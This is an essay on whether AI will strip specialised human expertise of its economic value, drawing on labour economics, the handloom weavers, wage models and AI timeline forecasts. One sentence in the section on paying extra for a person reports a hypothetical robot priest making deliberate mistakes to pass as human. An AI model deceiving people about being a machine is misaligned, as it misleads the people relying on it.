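# Whether AI will make specialised human knowledge obsolete

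## What it would mean for specialised knowledge to become obsolete

Economists, technologists and governments are debating whether artificial intelligence (AI) will make specialised human knowledge obsolete. Much of the best-paid work in rich countries rests on knowledge that takes years to learn, such as how to read a medical scan, draft a contract or land an aircraft. AI systems do a growing share of this work, and a company that has trained one system can run many copies of it cheaply. Some conclude that such knowledge will soon earn its holders nothing. Others expect AI to change which knowledge is scarce, or expect experts to stay necessary because of how the parts of their work fit together, what they know or how much other people trust them. People in this debate often use the same words, especially "obsolete", to mean different things.

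### Expertise and its price

Expertise is knowledge or skill that a task requires, that takes time to acquire, and that most workers lack. A skill that nearly every adult has, such as reading a street sign, is not expertise, even if it is useful. Nobody can learn every field, so people specialise, dividing knowledge among themselves so that each person learns one field in depth. A generalist has moderate knowledge of many fields and deep knowledge of none.

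Autor and Thompson (2024), two researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), compare two American jobs in their lecture *Does automation replace experts or augment expertise?* Crossing guards, who stop traffic so that children can cross the road, had median yearly earnings of $36,370, while air traffic controllers had $137,380. Both make quick decisions that keep vehicles from killing people. The difference, Autor (2024) explains in *AI Could Actually Help Rebuild The Middle Class*, is that controllers need years of education and apprenticeship, while most US states require no formal training for crossing guards. Most controllers could therefore fill in for a guard immediately, but hardly any guards could do a controller's job.

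Scarcity value is the part of a worker's pay that exists because few people can do the work. The guard's wage roughly measures what an employer must pay for almost anyone's time, so much of the extra $101,000 the controller earns is probably scarcity value, though some of it may compensate for strain and responsibility. For Autor, expertise earns this premium only if it is both necessary for some goal and scarce. AI could therefore remove the premium either by doing the work itself, so that nobody needs the knowledge, or by helping so many more people do the work that the knowledge stops being rare.

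### Jobs, tasks and machines

A job is a set of tasks done by one person. Autor and Thompson point out in *Beyond Job Displacement* that radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical images, also consult with patients, coordinate with other doctors, manage staff and keep up with research, and that plumbers diagnose faults, estimate costs, order supplies and explain problems to customers as well as fixing pipes. Automation transfers tasks from a person to a machine, so it can remove a large part of a job without ending the job. Autor and Thompson theorise that pay then depends on whether the remaining tasks need more expertise or less.

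AI substitutes for experts when it lowers demand for their work and complements them when it raises that demand. Which happens depends partly on tacit knowledge, which people use but cannot fully state as rules, such as how to ride a bicycle. The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that we know more than we can tell. Older computer programs needed a programmer to write out every step, so tacit knowledge protected many professionals from being replaced by them. AI learns from examples instead, and how much of an expert's tacit knowledge it can acquire that way is one of the main points in dispute.

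Whether AI replaces experts depends on its cost as well as its ability. An AI agent, a system that carries out a task of many steps with little human direction, needs compute (the computing capacity used to run AI), which costs money. Its output also needs verification, which means checking that the work is correct and fit for its purpose. Tawil (2026) observes in *The AI Labor Debate*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US think tank, that even when a model is right 99 per cent of the time, people may still have to check all of its work. A firm that wants to replace an expert has to compare the expert's fee with the combined cost of compute and verification.

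### The handloom weavers

The handloom weavers of Britain are a standard example of workers whose skill lost its market value. They wove cotton cloth, mostly at home, for merchants who supplied the yarn and paid by the piece. Machines raised their pay at first. Spinning 100 pounds of cotton into yarn took more than 50,000 hours of labour in the early 1700s and about 300 by 1795, according to *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024). The cheap yarn still had to be woven by hand because there was no practical weaving machine yet, so spinning machines complemented the weavers. *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom* (Allen, 2017) estimates that from 1793 to 1817 weavers earned on average 93 per cent more than they would have if their pay had stayed at its old level of 70 per cent of a building labourer's. Allen treats the extra pay as the return to a skill that had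 become scarce.

The power loom was the substitute for hand weaving. William Horrocks, a manufacturer in Stockport, patented the first commercially successful design in 1802. Its shuttle crossed the cloth about 35 times a minute, averaged over the day, against 65 for a good hand weaver. It could compete because factories ran it for longer hours, employed women who earned less than the hand weavers, and used a new yarn-preparing machine that let one weaver with an assistant mind two looms. By Allen's costing, it also could not have competed if hand weavers had not been highly paid. Had they still earned 70 per cent of a labourer's wage, a power loom would have had to reach about 70 crossings a minute to break even, a speed that engineers achieved only around 1820.

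Allen finds support for this in Ulster, where low-paid linen weavers kept their handlooms through the 1840s although the power loom needed only small changes to weave linen. Power looms spread there after the Famine cut the labour supply and raised wages. The higher pay that scarcity brings workers also increases the reward for automating their work. The same incentive applies to AI, since top American lawyers, as Tawil notes, often bill more than $1,000 an hour.

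Allen gives these figures for the British cotton trade:

| Year | Handloom weavers | Power looms | Share of cloth woven by power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1806 | 184,000 | hundreds | 0% |
| 1820 | 240,000 | 14,150 | 10% |
| 1832 | 227,000 | 100,000 | 55% |
| 1845 | 60,000 | 225,000 | 95% |
| 1860 | 10,000 | 400,000 | 100% |

The weavers' pay fell long before their jobs disappeared. Acemoglu and Johnson report that the weavers' weekly earnings fell from 240 old pence in 1806 to 99 in 1820, while those of cotton factory workers stayed close to 120. The weavers had earned more than the factory workers until 1815. A parliamentary committee later estimated that a week's earnings bought 281 pounds of food around 1800 and 103 pounds by 1818–1825, averaged over flour, oatmeal, potatoes and meat. David Ricardo, the leading economist of the day, told Parliament in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the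 demand for labour, but in 1821 he published a new chapter retracting much of this.

The power loom was probably not the only cause, because pay was already falling when factories wove almost nothing. Newcomers kept entering the trade, which was easy to learn, and few people left it. Some weavers valued their independence over factory discipline, but Acemoglu and Johnson put more weight on the lack of other jobs. Weaving factories employed only about 11,000 people in 1820, and no other industry near the Lancashire weavers was booming. New kinds of work became widespread only after about 1850, too late for most of the people who had needed them.

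The handloom weavers are good evidence of how quickly scarcity value can disappear and how slowly people move when it does, but they are a weaker guide to fields that take a decade to enter. Acemoglu and Johnson describe handloom weaving as a trade with low barriers to entry that generally needed no great skill, so on a strict definition it barely counts as expertise. Weavers earned a premium because of a sudden shortage of workers, whereas surgeons are scarce because long training and licensing prevent newcomers from flooding into surgery within a few years.

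### Useless, worthless, or not worth learning

People who predict that expertise will become obsolete may be making any of three claims. They may mean that it will become useless, because AI will do the work as well without any person's knowledge as with it. They may mean that it will become worthless, because nobody will pay extra for it. Or they may mean that it is not worth learning, because someone who starts now will never earn enough to make up for the years of training. Each claim can be true while the others are false, though they are easy to confuse. A test in which AI outscored doctors, for example, would not settle what doctors will earn or whether anyone should study medicine.

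Human expertise in chess still has value, even though it no longer helps programs play better. For a short period, teams of a person and a program beat both people and programs playing alone. Then the programs improved so much that the human partner no longer helped, as Autor and Thompson recount. Spectators still follow human champions, sponsors still put up prize money, and parents still pay for lessons, because they value contests between people, which a stronger program can't replace.

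The weavers of 1820, by contrast, had knowledge that was still useful but no longer earned a wage premium. They made nine-tenths of Britain's cotton cloth, so the industry could not have run without their skill, yet they earned less than factory workers.

Whether something is worth learning depends on its future value. In 1806 weaving was useful and paid twice a factory wage, but it was a bad choice for a child of ten. By 1820, when the child was twenty-four, the pay had fallen to 99 pence. Longer training is worthwhile only if the higher pay lasts longer, so doubt alone may put students off a field whose present experts are doing well. Software may be a current example, since Autor and Thompson expect AI coding tools to raise the pay of senior engineers, who can spend more time on design, and to lower the pay of beginners, whose basic programming AI does faster and cheaper. Senior engineers'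 knowledge would then still be valuable, but the usual way of acquiring it would no longer pay. Knowledge can also be worth learning when it earns nothing, as when people learn a language or an instrument with no thought of selling the skill.

These three claims need different evidence. Comparisons of AI with experts, and of experts with and without AI, help show whether specialised knowledge is still useful, while pay and hiring data help show what it is worth. The case for learning a field depends on how useful and valuable its knowledge will be over a working life, and it is the hardest of the three to test.

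### Two questions that divide the camps

Tawil traces most of the disagreement about AI and work to how soon AI will do many work tasks reliably and how strong the forces that create new work are. The group Tawil calls the alarmed expect reliable AI within five to ten years and think those forces are weak. They include Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Mustafa Suleyman, who run Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft's AI division, and the economist Anton Korinek. Amodei has said AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. The patient expect reliable AI to take more than ten years and new work to appear at a moderate rate, as people move into supervising AI and into tasks that complement it. Tawil puts the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who call AI a "normal technology", and the economist Daron Acemoglu in this group. The excited disagree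 about timing but think the forces creating new work are strong. The investors Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan trust markets to create that work, while Autor thinks it is possible only if people develop and use AI well, and says this is not a forecast.

The patient view rests partly on doubts about the technology, but its holders also argue that firms take years to reorganise, that errors remain costly and that licensing rules limit who may do the work, so their position could hold even if AI improves rapidly. The excited view depends heavily on history. Autor and Thompson note that about 60 per cent of US employment in 2018 was in specialties that did not exist in 1940, and Autor, Chin and colleagues (2026) find in *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?* that new work creates new fields of expertise which earn a premium. Those who hold the alarmed view reply that earlier machines improved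 over decades and left people clear tasks to move to, whereas AI is improving within years and across many fields at once. Even in the favourable historical cases, the gains often went to people other than those displaced. Autor and Thompson concede that displaced factory workers rarely became programmers.

Tawil's questions are about jobs, but employment in an occupation can grow while the value of its expertise falls. Between 1980 and 2018 the number of US inventory clerks grew by 175 per cent while their wages fell by 13 per cent, which Autor and Thompson attribute to computers taking over the harder parts of the work. The camps may also be right at different times. Tawil suggests that the patient could be right for some years while adoption is slow, until a research breakthrough removes the main obstacles and abruptly brings about what the alarmed fear or the excited hope for.

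## The case that AI will strip human expertise of its value

Some people who build AI predict that it will soon outdo human experts at nearly everything. Economists who have modelled such a world find that experts' pay would fall towards the cost of having a machine do the same work.

### What Gates, Musk and Amodei predict

Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates said on American television in February 2025 that expertise is still "rare", since people depend on finding a great doctor or a great teacher. He said AI will make great medical advice and tutoring free and commonplace over the next decade. Becker's Hospital Review reported in *AI will end scarcity of medical expertise, Bill Gates says* (2025) that he expects people to be unnecessary "for most things" within ten years, though he added that there will be some things "we reserve for ourselves". His prediction is about what patients and pupils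 will pay for advice and doesn't cover what doctors and teachers will earn.

Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla, went further than Gates on a podcast in January 2026 by including work that takes physical skill as well as knowledge. He said that by 2030 there will probably be more of Tesla's humanoid Optimus robots that are great surgeons than there are surgeons on Earth. According to Fortune, he also expects AI to exceed the intelligence of all humans combined by 2030, and thinks nobody will need retirement savings in ten or twenty years.

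Amodei of Anthropic published an essay in the same month, *The Adolescence of Technology*. He wrote that powerful AI could be one or two years away but might also be considerably further out, and described it as a "country of geniuses", perhaps 50 million of them, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner. Axios, in *Behind the Curtain*, quotes him as thinking that AI may be more capable than everyone in one to two years, but his forecast about entry-level jobs extends to five, so he expects some delay between what AI can do and what employers do with it. The jobs forecast also concerns beginners, who have the least expertise to lose. Ojha's *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI* reports Amodei's argument that displaced workers will not be able to move into new jobs this time, because those jobs will mostly be cognitive work that AI can also do.

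By May 2026 Amodei's emphasis had changed. At a press briefing in New York he said that if AI automates 90 per cent of a job, people do the remaining 10 per cent, which expands to fill the working day and makes them perhaps ten times as productive. He cited the Jevons paradox, named after the 19th-century economist who noticed that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal. On this reasoning, cheaper legal work could mean more legal work and more lawyers. But he added that AI is moving faster than earlier technologies and could still cause a big disruption. *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026) suggests that either he updated his view on new evidence, or gloomy forecasts had become a political liability for a company in a lawsuit with the Pentagon.

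All three men have an interest in the matter. Musk's is the most direct, since he was predicting the success of his own company's product, which has already missed ambitious production targets. Gates's old company sells AI. Amodei's company sells it to employers whose staff it might replace, although he has also called AI companies a danger and asked for more scrutiny of them, which does not obviously help sales. Gates has cast doubt on precise dates, including Musk's, because he thinks AI is moving so fast that no expert can know whether it will replace workers in one year or in ten.

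### The argument in four premises

None of these statements explains why experts' pay should fall. A complete argument needs four premises:

1. AI matches human experts across cognitive work.
2. Once one system can do the work, anyone can run more copies of it for the price of the compute.
3. No necessary task remains that only a human expert can do.
4. Customers accept AI in place of experts, and the law allows it.

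If all four premises hold, an expert's knowledge has no scarcity value, because anyone can rent a substitute for it. If one fails, so does the part of the conclusion that depends on it.

AI could strip one kind of expertise of its value without matching every kind of expert. If it matched radiologists but not psychiatrists, radiologists might lose their scarcity value while psychiatrists kept theirs. A displaced radiologist could then retrain in a neighbouring field where experts were still scarce. If AI matched experts across fields, radiologists would lose that option and be in a similar position to the Lancashire weavers, who had almost no other work to move into.

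AI might match every expert but remain expensive. A hospital would keep its doctors if the compute needed to replace them cost more than their pay. The doctors' knowledge would no longer be unique, but it would still be useful, and they could still earn a living from it, with their pay limited by the cost of the AI.

Amodei's remark about the remaining 10 per cent of a job contradicts the third premise. If a surgeon must still do one essential step, AI's work on all the other steps is worth nothing without the surgeon, whose pay may even rise. The conclusion about whole jobs therefore fails, but expertise can still lose its value. If the doctor's remaining task is to comfort the patient, many people without a medical degree could do it well.

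Finally, patients may refuse AI, or the law may forbid it. Autor and Thompson expect AI tools to let nurse practitioners make diagnoses that only doctors may make now, and they are sure that medical guilds will try to block this. If the guilds succeed, doctors will keep their high pay, but it will depend on licensing laws, and their knowledge could be useless by then.

### Why pay would fall to the cost of compute

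If an AI agent uses $30 worth of compute to review a contract as well as a lawyer would, no client has a reason to pay a lawyer $300 for the review. A lawyer who wants the work has to match the $30 price, however long they spent training.

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Pascual Restrepo, a Yale economist who sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, builds a model of the whole economy on this logic. He assumes that AI can eventually do every kind of work given enough compute, including physical work through the machines it controls, and that compute grows without limit. Each task has a number, α, for the compute AI needs to do what one person does in a given time.

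Restrepo then divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work is work that the economy must keep expanding if it is to keep growing, and his examples include producing energy, advancing science and feeding people. Supplementary work is work that people value but that growth does not depend on, perhaps crafts, hospitality or judging court cases. The number of workers is limited and compute is not, so AI ends up doing every bottleneck task, sometimes alongside people. From then on, an hour of human work in such a task is worth the compute that it saves. Restrepo writes the wage of people with skill *s* as

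W(s) = A × CEU(s)

Here A is the output that the economy gains from one more unit of compute. CEU(s), the skill's "compute-equivalent units", is the compute that AI would need to replace someone with the skill in whichever of their tasks is hardest for a machine. Pay is even lower in supplementary work that employers leave to people, because employers would automate the work if people cost more than the machine. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), which models how firms combine people and AI, similarly finds that a worker with the AI's capabilities is worth exactly the rent of one machine.

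In Restrepo's formula, wages depend on how hard the work is for a machine, not on years of training. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in the 1980s that seeing, walking and handling objects, which people do without effort, take enormous amounts of computation, while mathematics and logic take little. The ceiling on an accountant's hourly wage could therefore be lower than on a cleaner's. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) extends the theory to account for this difference. If physical tasks need several orders of magnitude more compute than cognitive ones, people may go on doing them for a very long time, and labour may keep a significant share of national income. Surgeons might benefit from this and plumbers would, but radiologists would not.

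Experts' pay need not fall steadily as AI takes over their work. In Restrepo's model, workers with a skill move to its remaining tasks as AI takes over the others, and their wages can jump up as well as down. If software is what limits automation and compute is plentiful, the wage drops suddenly when AI learns the skill's last task, because until then only people with the skill could do that task. If compute is the limit, the wage falls gradually. In both cases, people whose work AI cannot yet do may earn large temporary premiums, so high pay among today's experts is weak evidence that their pay is safe.

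Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, rank tasks by how much compute a machine needs to do them and let the level that machines can reach rise each year. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is their term for AI that can do every task a person can. They simulate four futures:

| Scenario | Tasks left for people | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Fewer each year, but never none | Rise roughly in step with output, about 2% a year |
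| Baseline AGI | None after 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
| Aggressive AGI | None after 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many go at once, but a long tail of hard tasks remains | Collapse, then recover from about year 9 |

Wages collapse before machines can do everything because displaced workers crowd into the tasks that remain. Once there are more workers than those tasks can absorb, some have to compete with machines for other work, and everyone's wage falls to the machines' price. In the fourth scenario, wages recover because investment eventually makes machines so plentiful that labour is scarce again in the tasks only people can do. These scenarios are illustrations based on assumed numbers, and the result depends mainly on whether there is an upper limit to the difficulty of human work. Korinek and Suh give a reason to think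 there is, since the brain's computing power is finite.

They also consider workers with different levels of skill. When machines reach a worker's level, that worker's human capital (the economic value of what a person knows) becomes worthless, so the most knowledgeable people lose the most. The shrinking group of workers who are still more skilled than the machines earns more and more. This inequality can keep growing forever if there is no upper limit to the level machines can reach, but if there is a limit, even the most skilled workers eventually lose their wage premium.

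The two models differ on whether workers would be poorer. In Restrepo's model, total wages would be higher than before AGI. A group of workers could always separate from the AI economy and produce as people did before, so competitive employers must pay workers at least what they would earn on their own. However, he starts from an economy without any compute. Korinek and Suh start from one in which machines already do about 61 per cent of tasks, so workers who separated would need machines too and would have to outbid the AI economy for them. Restrepo accepts that his argument fails if production relies on scarce things other than compute and skill. Even where it holds, it applies only to total wages, so a surgeon's pay could fall to that of a porter while the average rises.

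Autor and Thompson treat the same end point as the second of two scenarios, in which human labour loses all its scarcity value. Other things would still be scarce, such as beachfront houses and social status, but most people would have nothing to sell in exchange for them. About 60 per cent of the value produced in industrialised countries now goes to workers. Autor and Thompson worry that if labour lost its value, people would lose a source of purpose, a few owners of machines would decide who gets what, and democracy might not survive once voters no longer seemed to contribute. In their first scenario, new work appears that nobody can yet imagine, and they do not say which of the two is more likely.

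Restrepo's predictions are about a world with AGI and abundant compute, as Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) point out in *Discussion*, their response to him. He estimates that a brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18 operations a second. The Moravec note puts the world's AI compute in 2025 at about 10^22, which is equivalent to between ten thousand and a million brains. Even at the lowest estimate for a brain, Amodei's fifty million geniuses would need about fifty times the 2025 total, unless AI can do expert work with far less computation than a brain. It may well be able to do so in the abstract subjects that people find hard.

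### Comparative advantage

Many economists reply that people would have work even if AI were better at everything. They rely on comparative advantage, David Ricardo's idea that each producer should do the work for which it gives up the least. Noah Smith's blog post *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (Noahpinion, 2024, reposted 2026) uses the example of a doctor. In an hour's appointment, a human doctor produces $200 of value, and an AI using a certain amount of compute produces $1,000. The same compute would produce $2,000 in electrical engineering. Using it for medicine would give up half that value, so the human doctor still sees the patient, although the AI is five times better at the job.

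The doctor in Smith's example stays in medicine because of the numbers Smith chose. Suppose instead that in an hour an AI can make 20 diagnoses or give 40 lessons, while a doctor can make one diagnosis or give four lessons, all of equal quality. The AI gives up two lessons for each diagnosis, and the doctor gives up four. The doctor should therefore teach, even though the AI can also give ten times as many lessons an hour.

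The price of compute limits the doctor's pay. If running the AI for an hour costs *r*, and it can teach 40 lessons in that time, each lesson costs *r*/40. No school will pay a human more than that for the same lesson, so the doctor can earn at most *r*/10 an hour by teaching four lessons. Diagnosing would bring in at most *r*/20 an hour.

| Price of an AI-hour | Most the doctor can earn by diagnosing | Most the doctor can earn by teaching |
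|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | $100 an hour | $200 an hour |
| $200 | $10 an hour | $20 an hour |
| $20 | $1 an hour | $2 an hour |

Comparative advantage preserves human work, because the doctor always has something to do, but not the value of medical expertise. The doctor's years of training add nothing to their income, since a person who never went to medical school but can also give four lessons an hour earns exactly the same.

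The specialism can survive if AI's lead in medicine is smaller than its lead elsewhere. If the doctor managed three diagnoses an hour, medicine would pay up to 3*r*/20, which is more than teaching pays. Medical training would then add *r*/20 an hour to the doctor's pay, or $100 when an AI-hour costs $2,000 and $1 when it costs $20. Even if a specialism survives, its premium shrinks as compute gets cheaper. Better software can also reduce pay. If an AI-hour came to yield 400 lessons at the same price, the most the doctor could earn by teaching would drop from *r*/10 to *r*/100 an hour.

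The reply therefore depends on how scarce compute stays. Smith argues that compute won't become almost free, because a richer society finds ever more valuable uses for AI, which keeps pushing up the price of using compute for anything else. Restrepo's model only partly supports this. In the model, the value of a unit of compute falls as compute accumulates and then settles at a fixed level above zero, so wages stop falling but also stop growing with the economy. Korinek and Suh expect compute to earn very high returns while it is scarce, perhaps for a long time, and then the same returns as other capital. The disagreement is partly about whether manufacturers can keep adding compute. Smith thinks this will be hard, since the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years.

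In the 2026 repost, Smith stresses that the claim always depended on AI facing a limit that people do not. If AI is instead limited by energy or land, it competes with people for them. Horses lost that kind of competition. They kept their comparative advantage in pulling things, but once there were cars, the land and human care that horses needed were worth more in other uses. Smith favours laws to keep data centres from taking too much energy and land. *On Comparative Advantage and AGI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that no economic law guarantees enough jobs for everyone who wants one, or pay above subsistence.

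Comparative advantage can also shift faster than people can train as experts. Smith imagines AI taking over medicine, then people taking it back a decade later as AI is put to better uses, by which time the medical schools would have withered. Within a job, comparative advantage does not always decide who does each task. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026), which models work as a sequence of steps, a firm may give AI a step at which a person has the advantage simply because AI is doing the steps on either side.

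Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* gives a more hopeful view of radiologists' prospects. It argues that compute is better used on thousands of other scans than on talking to one patient, which leaves radiologists the rest of their job, including judging whether an abnormality needs treatment. This may be right for now, but it protects medical expertise only as long as that judgement needs a doctor, which comparative advantage alone cannot show.

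### Paying extra for a person

Parents may prefer a human teacher, and patients a human doctor, even when AI is just as good. This preference raises the ceiling on pay. If parents pay $10 more for each lesson from a person, the teaching doctor can earn up to *r*/10 + $40 an hour, which is still $40 if compute is free. The preference can therefore support wages even when compute is too cheap for comparative advantage to do so.

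Patients' preference for a human can also keep the doctor in medicine. With AI-hours at $20, a patient who pays $60 extra for a human diagnosis makes medicine worth $61 an hour, against $42 for teaching. Whether the $60 pays for medical knowledge depends on what patients want. If they want a kind person to explain what the AI found, anyone kind and articulate can do the job, and competition will bring the $60 down towards an ordinary wage. If they want someone who knows medicine, even though the knowledge adds nothing to the diagnosis, the training will still have a market value, much as chess players' skill does.

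Korinek and Suh use the term "nostalgic jobs" for work that society chooses to keep human, such as that of priests, judges and lawmakers. In their model, enough of these jobs can keep labour scarce and wages growing even when machines could do everything. Holding back automation more generally has the same effect, but the economy gives up a growing share of its potential output, eventually almost all of it. They doubt that every nostalgic job would last. If AI judges proved plainly fairer than human ones, it could become hard to defend leaving verdicts to people. Robots may also become difficult to tell from humans, and a robot priest could make small deliberate mistakes to pass as human.

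Restrepo doubts that people would really prefer a human. He asks whether readers would still insist on a human therapist if an AI were as good as the best in the world, never tired and was available at any hour. He also asks whether parents would keep a sick child from better treatment because it lacked "the human touch". In his model, a preference for people is just a higher α, a shortfall that AI can overcome with more compute. He accepts that hospitality and live performance may stay human, because replicating them takes a lot of compute and growth does not need them.

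Restrepo is more persuasive about medicine than about live performance. A patient goes to a doctor mainly to get better, so a more effective treatment is a strong reason to accept a machine. A concert audience has come partly to see a person play, and more compute cannot make up for that person's absence. Most highly paid expertise, in medicine, law, engineering or finance, is valued more for its results than for being done by a person.

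### When AI might match every expert

Forecasts of when the first premise will come true have changed a lot in one year. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) was still moderately pessimistic about the short term. He argued that AI companies were paying to train models in particular skills, such as using a web browser or building financial models in Excel, which would make little sense if an AI that learns as people do were close.

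In November 2026, Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expected AI to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and thought 2027 was plausible. Earlier in the year, he would have said superintelligence was at least the better part of a decade away. Much of the change came from AI's progress in mathematics. In 2024, models could barely solve problems from a high-school competition. In autumn 2026, one took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, among the most famous in the subject.

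Patel's argument starts with mathematics, moves to AI research and then extends to every other field. AI is best at problems with a clear test of success, where persistence and wide knowledge help. The philosopher Toby Ord has objected that there is very little evidence of AI asking powerful questions or finding new fields of mathematics. Patel answers that AI companies don't need this, because they want training recipes that work, even without new theory. Patel expects that once AI matches the best people at AI research, a single year will bring so much progress that AI will soon match them in every other field. There are signs that this has begun. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, concluded after three months inside Anthropic that the company was progressing on well-scoped tasks at twice the rate of a year earlier, and that most of the acceleration probably came from its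 use of AI.

The last step of the argument, which matters most to doctors and lawyers, is the one that mathematics supports least. A computer can check a proof quickly, but it may take years to find out whether a treatment worked. Patel also does not think that experts are already replaceable. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel calls it totally wrong to conclude that a system like GPT-6 can automate all white-collar work, since models still lack basic abilities to learn.

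Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that AI can keep making AI research more efficient, with a fixed stock of compute and real data, for long enough to fit perhaps ten years of progress into six months. In a discussion that Patel (2026) hosted, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, he called the evidence for this insufficient and put the chance of it happening in the next three years at 10 to 20 per cent. His median date for full automation is 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*, puts the chance above 50 per cent and thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI research becomes fully automatic in 2027.

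Erdil has also shortened his timelines. According to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, he once expected AI that drives substantial economic growth to take 30 to 35 years or more, though this is not quite the same as full automation. He predicts that in 2027 robots will do simple physical tasks, such as folding laundry, at about human speed. If he is right, robots would have to progress from such tasks to surgery in about three years to meet Musk's forecast.

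Someone who starts medical school in 2026 will probably finish specialist training in the mid-2030s, after Patel's date and before Erdil's median. Even if a forecaster correctly predicts when AI will match every expert, experts will not necessarily lose their pay then, because the other premises must hold too. Narayanan (2026) argues in *What will be left for us to work on?* that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work, although he takes self-improving AI seriously and expects future jobs to be radically different. Autor and Thompson are highly confident that most adults will still work in 2030, in jobs much like today's, and less certain about 2040 and 2050.

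## The case that generalists with AI will replace specialists

Specialists could lose work long before AI matches every expert if people with moderate knowledge and a good AI system can do the same work well enough. If AI makes knowledge easy to get, people may also have less reason to specialise.

### Why people specialise

Becker and Murphy (1994), in *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge*, treat specialisation as a trade-off. A doctor who only does surgery is more productive than one who operates occasionally, because the specialist gets more practice and has more reason to study surgery. But specialists have to combine their work, and larger groups are more prone to misunderstanding and shirking. Paediatricians in a city don't each specialise in one childhood disease, because parents often don't know what is wrong with their child and would have to visit several doctors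 to find out. They do specialise in diseases that take a lot of knowledge to treat, such as cancer and liver disease.

In their model, *n* people share the tasks needed to make something, so each person covers 1/*n* of them. Each person's net output is

y = B(H, n) − C(n)

where B is output per person, H is general knowledge and C is the cost per person of coordinating the group. In the version they work out, B rises in proportion to n^θ, and θ measures how much time spent learning a task improves a person's work on it. The best group size is the one at which an extra member would add as much to coordination costs as to output. Adam Smith had thought that the size of the market set the limit on specialisation. Becker and Murphy think that coordination costs usually set it first.

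Suppose that B is 8√n, so θ is one half, and that C is n. One person working alone produces a net 7 units, and a group of 16 produces a net 16 units each, the most for any group size. If more general knowledge doubles B, the best group grows to 64 people and each of them covers a much narrower range of tasks. Becker and Murphy use this effect of knowledge to explain why specialisation has increased. Probably no more than 15 per cent of American physicians were specialists in the nineteenth century, compared with over 75 per cent by the time they wrote. British civil engineers founded their institution in 1818, and the mechanical, electrical and automobile engineers had all formed separate societies by 1906.

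The economist Benjamin Jones called the effect of this growth on later generations the "burden of knowledge". Each generation of researchers has more to learn before it can add anything new, so they study for longer, choose narrower fields and rely more on colleagues. In a 2009 study of American patents, Jones found that inventors were becoming more specialised, more likely to work in teams and older when they produced their first invention.

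### What cheap knowledge would change

In Becker and Murphy's terms, the case for generalists is that AI reduces θ. If an AI system can supply the skill, a person's years of study add less to the work. In the example above, lowering θ from a half to a quarter shrinks the best group from 16 people to two or three, each covering about two-fifths of the tasks. If θ fell to zero, nobody would gain by specialising, and people would do best working alone because they would not have to coordinate.

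AI could also increase specialisation. If it halved the effort needed for coordination, for example by summarising one specialist's work for another, the best group in the example would grow back to about six people. If it speeds up discovery, it adds to general knowledge, and growth in general knowledge has historically increased specialisation. Automation can also narrow a job directly. *Automation Enables Specialization*, a field experiment with supermarket cashiers, starts from the observation that cashiers who scanned purchases faster took longer to collect payments. When a machine takes over one of the two tasks, the cashier can put more effort into the other without needing to coordinate with a colleague.

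The claim that generalists will gain has been most common in software. Willison (2026) quotes the programmer and author Martin Fowler, who wrote that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, "are eating specialty skills". Fowler expects companies to make less use of developers who specialise in the parts of a program that users see or the servers behind them, because knowing how to direct AI will matter more than knowing the details of each platform. He wonders whether this will bring "expert generalists" more recognition, or whether companies will instead have AI write code that works around the divisions between specialisms.

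Noah Smith gives a different reason in Noahpinion's *Salarymen, specialists, and small businesses*. AI's strengths and weaknesses change so quickly that companies can't tell which skills they will need. In 2025 they could judge software engineers on how well they wrote code, but in 2026 they had to judge them on how well they checked and maintained AI-written code. Smith therefore expects companies to hire people who keep finding out what AI does badly and fill the gaps. He compares them to Japanese "salarymen", whom companies moved between departments such as personnel, accounting and product design. He expects specialists to keep their place in jobs whose tasks one person has to do together, an idea from a theory by the economists Luis Garicano, Jin Li and Yanhui Wu.

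Smith concedes that the salaryman system may not have been very efficient and may have contributed to Japan's low white-collar productivity. Some software engineers who commented on the post also rejected its main example, arguing that their job is to define and solve problems and that writing code was never the most important part of it. If so, AI has changed their tools more than their expertise. The salaryman comparison is also complicated because salarymen have a kind of expertise themselves. They are valuable because they know their company's systems and people, knowledge that only one employer will pay for but that takes years to learn and that outsiders lack.

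Some companies are already giving people broader work. Charter, a publication about the workplace, reports that Walmart's head of human resources expects office roles to become more generalist, with one person using AI to work across several areas of human resources. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on interviews with people at 58 businesses that use its Claude models, found that the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles. *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026), an account of the interviews on the Chinese business news site Huxiu, describes a former airport operations manager who built software to track vehicles. It also describes a quality inspector at a chemical plant who had never programmed, and who learned only from Claude that the language they were using was Python, but built a program to monitor filtration rates.

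These two people replaced a programmer, but they were not generalists. The inspector knew which filtration rates mattered, and AI supplied the programming skill. AI can therefore reduce the demand for one kind of specialist by widening what another can do. Somebody also has to maintain the new software. According to Huxiu, the operations director of a large law firm gave up a plan to build a recruitment dashboard this way after working out the full cost. Anthropic sells the AI and interviewed its own customers, so its examples are better evidence of what is possible than of what is typical.

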